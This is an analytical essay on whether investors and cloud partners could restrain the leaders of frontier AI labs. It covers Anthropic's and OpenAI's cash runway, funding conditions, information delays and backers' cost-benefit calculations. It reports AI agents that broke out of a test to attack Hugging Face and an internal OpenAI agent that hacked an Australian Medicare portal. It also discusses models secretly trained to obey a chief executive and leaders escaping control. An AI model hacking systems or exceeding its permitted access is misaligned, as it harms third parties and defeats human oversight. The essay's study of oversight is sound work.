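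### Anthropic's runway

Runway is how long a company can pay its bills without raising more money. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The total, $131.7 billion, equaled 93% of all the capital it had raised.

Anthropic then sold 956 million shares at $83 each in November, raising $79.3 billion. It also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports. Together, the two sales come to about $105.3 billion before fees. This total excludes the 23 million shares the founders sold, because they kept that money. The calculation below also leaves out the underwriters' option on another 147 million shares, which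 would add roughly $12 billion.

With the June balance, Anthropic therefore had about $237 billion. Its bills and income looked like this:

- **Compute:** Anthropic's commitments come to $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and then average $117.2 billion a year until the end of 2030, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).
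- **Revenue:** Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports. Four such quarters would make $67.8 billion.
- **Other costs:** Third-quarter costs were about $17.5 billion. Subtracting $9.9 billion for compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, which used no cash, leaves $5.6 billion, or $22.5 billion a year.

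If revenue stays at the third-quarter level, the first year's shortfall is therefore:

$70.7 billion + $22.5 billion − $67.8 billion = $25.4 billion

The shortfall would be about $71.9 billion in later years because the compute bill rises. The table shows how long the money would last from 30 September 2026.

| Anthropic's revenue | Runway on June's cash alone | Runway with November's money |
|---|---|---|
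| Stays at the third-quarter level | 2.5 years | 3.9 years |
| Falls by half | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Stops completely | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |

These estimates assume that Anthropic had as much cash at the end of September as in June, signs no new compute contracts, keeps its other costs level and spreads its payments evenly after the first year. They ignore taxes, interest and debt repayments. The first assumption is probably close, since Anthropic wasn't using up cash. Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question* (2026) cites the brokerage Ashika, which put Anthropic's free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) at $5.6 billion for the first nine months of the year.

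Even the top row is a pessimistic scenario by recent standards, because revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters. Ashika estimates that Anthropic breaks even when it earns $1.20 to $1.25 for each dollar it spends on compute. Given its commitments for next year, it would need revenue of $85 billion to $88 billion, which is 25% to 30% above the third-quarter rate. With that much growth, it can get through the year without drawing on its savings.

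Revenue could fall by half, though. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic's own bills are fixed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, so the middle row also shows roughly what would happen if all three stopped reselling Claude and none of those customers bought it from Anthropic directly. Together, the three could shorten Anthropic's runway by more than a year, but its leader would still have plenty of time.

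Anthropic can't make its money last much longer by cutting back on compute. About 80% of an earlier $518 billion estimate of its compute spending was for capacity that it couldn't cancel or would have to pay for even if it didn't use it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). These commitments give investors some leverage in the longer run, because if Anthropic's growth stalled, it would need to raise more money from them while it still owed its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

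An investor boycott in November 2026 would not have restrained Dario Amodei quickly. Even if nobody had bought a share and revenue had stopped growing, Anthropic could have paid its bills until about spring 2029. It would have had to give up some expansion, which might have slowed its next generation of models, but it could still have run its existing ones.

### OpenAI's runway

OpenAI depends much more on new money. It expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, according to a company presentation seen by the *Financial Times* and summarised in CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). OpenAI expects revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, and plans to spend about $856 billion on compute over the five years.

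In the forecast, OpenAI burns an average of $55.6 billion a year. It raised $122 billion in March 2026. If all of that money arrived by the end of March and OpenAI had no other cash, the money would last 2.2 years, until about June 2028. The *Financial Times* similarly reports that OpenAI is on course to use up March's money by 2028. The actual date depends on how the burn varies from year to year and how much older money is left, and OpenAI hasn't published its cash balance.

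OpenAI's recent losses suggest a slightly longer runway. In *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, Jin reports a third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. At that rate OpenAI would lose $43.6 billion a year, and $122 billion would last 2.8 years. But operating loss leaves out some uses of cash, such as buying equipment.

OpenAI was raising more money as Anthropic prepared to go public. It had received about $11 billion by 6 November and $15 billion by 12 November, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. At the burn rate OpenAI forecasts, $15 billion would last a little over three months. Anthropic's share sales brought in seven times that amount.

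OpenAI's figures are less reliable than Anthropic's, which come from a regulatory filing. The burn forecast and quarterly results come from OpenAI documents that journalists saw but the public can't check. The size and price of the November round come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg and CNBC.

OpenAI's annualised revenue (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) is even less certain. The Paypers (2026) traces a figure of $50 billion in October to one unnamed Reuters source, who also said that OpenAI expected $70 billion by the end of the year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that $50 billion was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month earlier. OpenAI may have overstated its revenue, or someone may have mistaken the year-end forecast for current revenue.

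If every investor refused to fund OpenAI from December 2026, it would probably have about a year and a half before the money ran out. The pressure would start sooner, because lenders and data-centre owners would want payment in advance from a customer that might fail. Sam Altman could delay new data centres and cut research. A year and a half is also a long time in an industry where Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in the year to September 2026.

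Investors will probably have the most power over OpenAI around its postponed stock-market listing. Greg Brockman, the company's president, believes it will be ready to list in 2027. If the listing raised as much as Anthropic's share sales, it would pay for nearly two more years of cash burn at the forecast rate. Private investors can reduce this power by funding OpenAI beforehand. Bloomberg's *OpenAI projects burning through $354 billion by 2030*, whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, reported that a new private round could let OpenAI delay its listing by another one or two quarters.

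Withholding money would have far less effect on Google DeepMind and Meta, because advertising profits pay for their AI work. It would constrain Elon Musk only if SpaceX's spending exceeded the combined money from its listing, Anthropic's payments for compute and its other businesses.

### How investors pressed OpenAI to restructure

Investors can change a lab before it runs out of cash by attaching conditions to the money they promise. The best-documented case is OpenAI's restructuring in 2024 and 2025.

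OpenAI's nonprofit controlled its for-profit arm, where investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in. The nonprofit would get anything above that. In October 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion on condition that OpenAI become a more ordinary for-profit business within two years. If it failed, their investment would become debt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. OpenAI lost about $5 billion that year, so the debt would have been a serious burden.

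In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which its nonprofit would have given up control in return for shares. OpenAI said investors wanted to back it but, given how much capital it now required, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." The company had closed the $6.6 billion round only two months earlier.

SoftBank attached a bigger condition the following spring. It agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, the largest private funding round that any company had announced. The first $10 billion would come early and the rest around the end of 2025. If OpenAI hadn't completed its restructuring by 31 December, SoftBank could reduce the total to $20 billion.

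Microsoft could apply a different kind of pressure, because OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to convert the rights it held under the old structure into ordinary shares. Microsoft held out for months. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour, which might have led regulators to examine the partnership. The companies reached a tentative agreement in September and a final one in October. Microsoft used its approval to secure its 27% stake, a longer licence and a large cloud order.

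The attorneys general of California and Delaware forced the largest change to OpenAI's restructuring plan, though they had no money in the company. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Storyboard18 called this a sharp reversal that probably limited Altman's authority. Former employees, labour groups, other nonprofits and Musk had also opposed the original plan and added to the pressure, but OpenAI needed the attorneys general's approval. They gave it in October in return for the board rules and safety conditions that OpenAI now operates under.

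SoftBank paid the remaining money in December 2025 even though the nonprofit had kept control. Perhaps SoftBank cared more about ordinary shares without a limit on profits than about who appointed the directors. It may also have been unwilling to lose its place in a company whose value was rising quickly. Investors got most of the financial terms they had asked for, but none gained the right to choose a director.

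These conditions changed the structure of a frontier lab within about a year, so investors can clearly influence a lab by attaching conditions to their money. But Altman also wanted the change, which as first proposed would have removed a body that could dismiss him. The case therefore doesn't show that investors could force a change on a leader who opposed it.

Ordinary shares usually carry votes, and shareholders might have supervised Altman better than a nonprofit board whose predecessor had failed to keep him out in 2023. But those shareholders had asked for larger profits, and they could have welcomed a bid for dominance that made them richer.

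The conditions on Amazon's investment in OpenAI are harder to judge. Amazon promised $50 billion, the most of any investor in OpenAI's February 2026 round, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). When the two companies announced the deal, they said Amazon would invest $15 billion first and the other $35 billion once "certain conditions" were met, but they did not specify the conditions. If Amazon hasn't yet paid the $35 billion, OpenAI's runway is about seven and a half months shorter than the estimate above.

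Amazon could use such a condition to restrain Altman only if it concerned his conduct, and neither company has said that it does. A commercial condition, such as reaching a financial target, might even encourage him to take more risks to get the money. The same problem applies to any funding condition, so investors need to know what they want to prevent before they write one.

### When investors need the lab more

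Anthropic's listing shows that investors may demand few concessions when they want the shares badly enough. Buyers knew the founders would keep control, yet the company sold about a fifth more shares than planned, at a price above its target range. Altimeter Capital, an early investor, asked for $5 billion of stock, which its chief executive, Brad Gerstner, called the largest request in the firm's 20-year history.

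When investors ask for more shares than a company is selling, the company and its bankers decide who gets them. They can pass over an investor that demands a new safety rule and sell to one that doesn't. The rejected investor can still buy shares on the stock exchange later, but that money goes to whoever sells the shares, so the lab has no reason to bargain for it.

Before the listing, investors' doubts affected the price. The Paypers reports that investors put Anthropic's fair value at up to $2 trillion in early October, but were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. They were bargaining over how much of the company their money would buy, and the founders kept their 50.1% of the general vote.

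At the opening bell, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said, adding that the listing had put Anthropic in a stronger financial position and strengthened its resolve. If he keeps that promise, the money will protect the public from impatient shareholders, but it would also let a less scrupulous chief executive ignore shareholders who were worried.

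Labs have also tried to control where their investors put other money. In October 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had asked investors in its $6.6 billion round not to back five rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. Altman later said under oath, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that there was no general ban, but that investors with access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they took more than a passive stake in a competitor. Even this narrower rule gives investors a reason not to help a rival, and it might discourage them from complaining.

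The request didn't keep investors to one lab for long. Forge Global, a marketplace for private shares, lists Coatue, Founders Fund and Sequoia among Anthropic's backers. All three also joined OpenAI's November 2026 round, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. A large venture firm can therefore defy a lab's wishes and still be invited to invest again. It can also leave one lab and keep a stake in another, which makes refusal easier for the firm but no more harmful to the lab.

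Sovereign funds make it easier for labs to replace investors who refuse to fund them. Singapore's GIC led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, and Forge Global lists Abu Dhabi's MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority among the other participants. The same month, the Saudi company Humain put $3 billion into xAI. These investors have enough money to cover a large shortfall, and they may want different things in return than an American venture firm would.

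A lab's need for money can weaken its principles about where the money comes from, as happened at Anthropic. In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, and an investor from Abu Dhabi bought the largest block. In July 2025 *Wired* reported on an internal memo in which Amodei, the chief executive, told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states after all. He thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He also warned that the prospect of funding later rounds could give investors soft power over the company, which suggests he believed backers could influence a lab without any formal rights.

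OpenAI is closer to that position than Anthropic is. In autumn 2026 it set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, at $1.25 trillion, after technology shares fell and investors worried about the cost of AI infrastructure. This general nervousness reduced the target by at least $10 billion, more than most single investors could have withheld. But a group from the United Arab Emirates joined the round, and OpenAI asked banks to help it raise more from wealthy individuals and small investors. Thousands of small shareholders are much less likely than a large fund to negotiate conditions before investing.

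## Whether backers would know in time and act together

If a leader has already escaped control, an investor's refusal to fund them won't restrain them, and neither will votes, lawsuits or cut-offs of computing power. In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls frontier AI, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) say that people have control only if they can detect a serious problem and stop it "while intervention can still alter the outcome".

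Several delays add up before a backer can restrain a lab's leader. Someone has to notice what the leader is doing, and the news has to reach the backer. The backer's action may then take time to have an effect, as with the 90 days' notice that SpaceX would have to give Anthropic. Backers that need one another's help also have to agree on what the leader is doing.

### What reaches backers and what doesn't

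| Source of information | Who has it | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board seat | No cloud partner at OpenAI or Anthropic | What managers tell the directors | Anything managers keep from the directors |
| Observer seat | Microsoft at OpenAI, until July 2024 | The same, but without a vote | The same |
| Audited accounts | Everyone, for Anthropic; investors, for OpenAI | Revenue, spending and debts | Who uses the models, and for what |
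| Billing and usage data | Each cloud partner, for its own machines | How much compute the lab uses, and often whether it is training a model | The purpose of the work |
| Licensed models | Microsoft, for OpenAI's models | What those models can do | Models the lab hasn't handed over |

A newly listed American company has up to 45 days after a quarter ends to publish its results, so something Anthropic did on the first day of a quarter might not show up in its published figures for about four and a half months, and then only if it cost or earned a noticeable amount.

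Cloud partners see more, and sooner. According to Reuters, Anthropic told investors that the companies reselling Claude can see its pricing and commercial terms. At the end of 2025, outside companies, mainly these partners, were also collecting 60% of the money customers owed Anthropic. Some also get the technical and sales data described in the FTC study. Amazon would therefore learn quickly if Anthropic stopped selling a model, but it might not learn why.

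Backers would have the most trouble seeing the facts they most need. A cloud partner can detect a training run from billing data, but it can't tell from that data what the lab later does with an unreleased model, so a chief executive's private project could look like ordinary internal research or coding. The executive's instructions to a model might be a few lines of text, known only to the few people who wrote them and anyone who can read the lab's logs.

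Employees may notice something wrong, but their warnings usually go to managers. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The public learned of the emails in late September, and OpenAI's investors may not have known any earlier.

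### Microsoft's observer seat at OpenAI

Microsoft reportedly learned of Sam Altman's dismissal by OpenAI's board only minutes before the public did (Das, *Sam Altman sacking from OpenAI*, 2023). It then pushed for a place on the board (Axios, *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board*, 2024) and obtained an observer's seat. Its observer could attend board meetings and see confidential information but couldn't vote on anything, including the choice of directors (The Daily Star, *Microsoft leaves OpenAI board*).

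Microsoft gave up the seat in a letter dated 9 July 2024, less than eight months after Altman's return. It wrote that the new board had made significant progress, so its "limited role as an observer" was no longer necessary. Astro Awani's *Microsoft ditches OpenAI board observer seat to stave off antitrust scrutiny* (2024), a Reuters report, gives a different motive, easing British and American regulators' concerns about Microsoft's control. *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny* (Bass, 2024) reports that Apple dropped its own plan for a board role at the same time.

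The seat was a legal risk for Microsoft because it sells AI products that compete with OpenAI's. An observer can influence a board without voting, and can report a competitor's plans to his or her employer. The CMA considers board seats when it assesses a backer's influence, and American law forbids the same person from being a director of two competing companies. An observer isn't a director, but regulators can ask whether the difference matters in practice. European officials had decided in June 2024 that the partnership fell outside their merger rules, but the British and American inquiries were still open when Microsoft gave up the seat, which removed one piece of evidence against it.

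It probably lost less oversight than the word "board" suggests. An observer hears what managers tell the directors, and OpenAI's directors said they had dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid" with them. But an observer might notice directors asking for information and not getting it, which a set of accounts would not show.

### A break-in that took 84 days to report

One of OpenAI's accidents in 2026 shows roughly how long it can take for people outside a lab to learn of bad news. OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts released to the Australian parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's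 public health insurance, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 84 |
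| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 89 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 93 |
| 24 September | The public hears of it | 98 |

The delay was 83 days, counting from the break-in early on 19 June, Australian time. The usual figure of 84 days mixes two time zones.

It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft or any other backer heard about the incident before the Australian government did. OpenAI couldn't have warned anyone for the first 55 days because it hadn't noticed. It found the incident while reviewing billions of test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. A cloud partner might have had a record of the agent's traffic, but it would have had little reason to pick out one visit to a government website.

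A right to prompt notice could have helped a backer during the next 29 days, if OpenAI had honoured it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that collects the published accounts, reports OpenAI as saying that it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. An investor who asked in August might well have had to wait too while OpenAI finished its investigation. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

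OpenAI was quicker to recognise the Hugging Face attack, though still too slow to stop it. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the two companies first spoke about it around 20 July, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a United Nations panel, write that OpenAI's engineers had already seen some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

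These were accidents, but a leader acting on purpose would try to hide his plan. He might take longer than a hacking agent, though, and until AI can replace his staff, he would need helpers who might talk. If news of his plan took 84 days to get out and a cloud partner then gave 90 days' notice, he would have 174 days before he lost any computing power.

Officials can sometimes find out more than backers. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An attorney general can use legal powers to demand a company's documents, while a shareholder without a special contract right usually has to rely on what the company discloses.

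### Why backers would find it hard to act together

Amazon and Google could hurt Anthropic badly if they both stopped supplying it, but each would worry about being the only one to stop. If Google stopped and Amazon didn't, Google would lose a large customer to its competitor and Anthropic would keep operating.

Amazon and Google would also have legal reasons to be careful about acting together. Competitors risk breaking American antitrust law if they agree not to deal with another company, and Anthropic competes with both. Their non-voting shares help them argue that they don't control Anthropic, and a joint campaign to change its leadership would weaken that argument. Each could more safely suspend service to Anthropic alone, under its own contract, but neither could be sure that the other would follow.

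Even when one objection would be enough, each backer is better off if another makes it. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this problem the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a leader's plan would cost each of two backers $30 billion, and either could stop it by objecting but would lose $20 billion in business by doing so. Each would rather object than let the plan succeed, but would much prefer that the other did it.

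If they can't coordinate, a backer is indifferent between objecting and waiting when the expected cost is the same:

$20 billion = $30 billion × the chance that nobody else objects

That chance is two-thirds. With two backers, each stays silent two-thirds of the time, so both stay silent 44% of the time (2/3 × 2/3). With five, the chance that the other four all stay silent must be two-thirds, so each stays silent about 90% of the time, and the chance that nobody objects rises to 60%. Adding backers makes the lab less safe in this model because each can wait for more others to object.

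Backers can talk to each other, within the limits of competition law, and one of them may be the obvious one to act first. At OpenAI in 2023, that might have been Microsoft. The choice is less obvious now that Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia all have large interests in the company. Backers also agree faster about a public event, such as a dismissal, than about one company's suspicion based on confidential usage data that it may not be free to share.

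### Governance maps and decision registers

*Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, proposes two documents that a lab could publish without waiting for a law or for its competitors. A governance map would list who can stop the most dangerous steps, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. It would also list who can override those people and who must be told of an override. A decision register would record each consequential decision before anyone acts on it, along with who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the lab could still reverse it. An independent supervisor would read the full register, and the public would get a summary.

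The paper also asks large asset managers, pension funds and sovereign funds to put three questions to every lab they own: who inside can stop a decision, who outside checks it, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. It wants them to then publish which labs have answered, and vote accordingly. A proper answer names a person and a date, gives a number that others can measure, and either describes a stop that someone has used or tested or admits that nobody has. The pressure on investors is partly legal, since trustees who ignored a publicly named risk couldn't later claim that nobody knew. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want funds and cloud providers to make supervision a condition of providing money and compute.

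Voting accordingly would achieve little at Anthropic or SpaceX, where outside shareholders can't outvote the founders. The map looks more useful. Suppose Anthropic's map showed that two named people had to approve any use of its strongest model outside normal channels, and the next edition named only Dario Amodei. Every backer would see the change on the same day and could raise it with the others without revealing confidential data.

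A dishonest leader could publish a false map or keep a decision out of the register, though staff would know, and a listed company that misleads investors can face lawsuits. The register also wouldn't have revealed the Medicare break-in in June, because no person at OpenAI decided on it. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the idea. No frontier lab is publicly known to have adopted either document.

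### Outside evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. That month Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there were not yet any standards for what such evaluators should see or a settled way to pay for them.

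On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started to receive this access. The six-person team has office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish.

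OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own training or controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

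*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's September pledge. That seems right, since an employee who could speak freely only to approved colleagues would have unusually poor access.

Evaluators are useful to backers mainly because they can see unreleased models and publish what they find. Every backer would get the same facts from someone who doesn't sell cloud services. But Apollo looks for models that work against their developers' intentions, and a model secretly trained to obey the chief executive might be doing what its developer intended. METR has a better chance of catching a chief executive who did this at Anthropic, because its findings can cover the company's practices as well as its models.

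Neither lab has said that its evaluators can stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the evaluators unfavourably with bank supervisors, who don't depend on the bank for their pay and can order it to act. An evaluator who discovered a bid for dominance would have to persuade the lab's board, a government or the public to intervene, and could lose access in the meantime. Backers could reduce that risk by making their next investment only if the lab agrees to keep giving evaluators access and to tell investors at once if that access ends.

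## Whether backers would gain or lose by restraining a leader

Even if METR published proof that Anthropic's chief executive was trying to escape all control, Amazon would have to decide whether stopping him was worth the money. Its managers work for its shareholders, so they would compare what Amazon might lose if he succeeded with what it would lose by acting against him.

### What it would cost Amazon to act

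A backer comes out ahead by restraining a leader if:

p × q × L > C

Here p is the chance that the leader is making a bid for dominance that will succeed unless someone stops it, and q is the chance that the backer's action stops it. L is what the backer would lose, across everything it owns, if the bid succeeded. C is what the action costs the backer in equity value and sales.

Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $159 billion at the offer price, according to Asianet Newsable, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud. If cutting Anthropic off halved the value of the shares and ended the cloud contract, Amazon would lose $79.5 billion on the shares. It would lose only the profit on the contract, because it would also save the cost of serving Anthropic. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of about 35 cents on each dollar of sales in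 2025, which would come to $38.5 billion on this contract.

C = $79.5 billion + $38.5 billion = $118 billion

Nobody knows L. The table uses a round figure of $2.2 trillion for the value of everything Amazon owns, including its Anthropic shares. It shows how likely a successful bid would have to be before Amazon gained by cutting Anthropic off.

| Amazon's loss if the bid succeeded | Chance needed if restraint always works | Chance needed if it works half the time |
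|---|---|---|
| $100bn | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| $200bn | 59% | Never worthwhile |
| $550bn (a quarter of everything) | 21% | 43% |
| $1.1tn (half of everything) | 11% | 21% |
| $2.2tn (everything) | 5% | 11% |

The decision depends mostly on p and L, which are guesses. If Amazon's managers thought a bid would cost half the company and that restraint was sure to work, they would not restrain the leader at a 10% chance of a successful bid, but they would at 12%. Two honest managers could easily disagree about that chance by more than two percentage points.

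The cost is uncertain too. Amazon could rent the machines to someone else, and Anthropic's shares might recover if investors were relieved to see the leader go. But Amazon could also lose more than these amounts, because $110 billion is only the minimum Anthropic must spend and the $159 billion leaves out the notes Amazon hasn't yet converted.

A milder measure would be much easier to justify. For example, Amazon could refuse to sell Anthropic any new capacity until outside evaluators got better access. Suppose this cut the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic by a tenth, or about $16 billion. If half of Amazon's value was at stake and the measure was sure to work, it would be worthwhile if the chance of a successful bid was at least 1.4%. Amazon's stake has already lost about $16 billion in a single day. Anthropic's shares closed 17% up on their first day of trading and fell 8.5% on their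 second, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Ends Lower*.

Amazon's accounts would make restraint look worse than it was, because they would show the loss it caused but never a disaster it prevented. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. If Amazon halved the value of its Anthropic shares by cutting the company off, the loss would be nearly five times that gain and would normally appear in Amazon's results within months.

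### Why a backer might want the leader to win

In the table, a successful bid could only hurt Amazon, but a backer might share in the winnings. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, explains why a lab's suppliers may be especially keen to take risks. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the way companies lose their social aims under pressure to raise the share price. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by limiting ordinary shareholders' power. According to the chapter, they neglected a greater danger to the mission from "superstakeholders", the employees and cloud partners who own shares and whom the lab can't do without.

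A supplier paid only in cash wants a steady customer, because it gains nothing extra if the customer's gamble succeeds and may go unpaid if it fails. A supplier that also holds shares in the customer has less reason to want steadiness, because a large enough gain on the shares makes up for the risk of unpaid bills. This argument fits Amazon well, since it is a supplier with a very large number of shares. The chapter is about ordinary pressure for profit, though, and describes its account of events at OpenAI as partly speculation. A company may push a lab to release products too early and still be horrified by an attempt to escape the law.

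Limited liability gives investors another reason not to restrain a leader who takes risks. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but don't have to compensate anyone the company harms. Suppose an investor has $10 billion in a lab, and the leader's plan has a one-in-five chance of making the lab ten times as valuable and otherwise destroys it. Under the plan, the investor's stake is worth $20 billion on average, twice its current value. The investor would gain on average even if the plan's failure cost the public $1 trillion.

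The worst outcomes may not affect an investor's choices. Comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, thezvi remarks that the company might kill everyone, in which case both would perform identically. Nobody would be left to collect on either, so an investor who cares only about returns has no reason to pay for protection against that outcome.

A lab that had beaten its competitors could also charge whatever it liked. Suppose a successful bid had a 60% chance of tripling the value of Amazon's Anthropic shares, a gain of $318 billion, and a 40% chance of costing Amazon $1.1 trillion. Amazon's expected loss from a successful bid would be:

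0.4 × $1,100 billion − 0.6 × $318 billion = $249 billion

Amazon would then gain by cutting Anthropic off only if it put the chance of a successful bid above 47%. If the chance of the good outcome were 80%, Amazon would expect to gain about $34 billion from the bid and would never benefit from cutting Anthropic off.

Backers may also believe that some lab will win and prefer that it be their own. If stopping one leader only clears the way for another, restraint achieves less, and q in the formula falls. Investors also punish companies that seem to be losing. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that Samsung's value fell by more than $120 billion as investors worried that it was being left behind in AI. Amazon has less to fear from a rival lab than most backers because it has promised OpenAI $50 billion as well. SoftBank has more to fear because it has staked a great deal on OpenAI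 alone.

### When an escaped leader becomes dangerous to investors

Shareholders rely on courts to enforce their rights. If a leader could ignore the courts, he could stop paying dividends, cancel the shares or move the models to a company of his own, and shareholders could do nothing about it. In 2014, the former majority owners of Yukos, an oil company that the Russian state dismantled in the 2000s, won an arbitration award of about $50 billion, which Russia has refused to pay.

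A 60% chance of a good outcome for backers seems too high. A lab's leader needs backers now because he needs chips and money. If he won, he would have both, along with an AI workforce to replace anyone who objected. He could promise today to reward Amazon later, but nobody could make him keep the promise. An investor who thought this through would expect to lose everything, including assets unrelated to AI.

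But this danger comes late, when restraint works less well. The next table is based on invented probabilities and the assumption that a successful bid would cost Amazon all of its $2.2 trillion.

| What Amazon can see | Chance of a successful bid (p) | Chance that restraint works (q) | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps a strong model in-house and gives evaluators less access | 2% | 90% | $40bn |
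| The leader has removed independent directors and safety staff | 30% | 50% | $330bn |
| The leader can defy court orders | 80% | 2% | $35bn |

Cutting Anthropic off would cost Amazon $118 billion and would pay off only in the middle row. In the top row Amazon would probably be punishing an innocent company, and in the bottom row the cut-off would come too late. A fast-moving leader might also get from the top row to the bottom in the months before news leaks out. The milder measure would cost $16 billion and would pay off in the top row if it worked as well as a cut-off. A profit-minded backer therefore has good reason to ask for cheap safeguards early but little reason to take drastic action until the danger is obvious.

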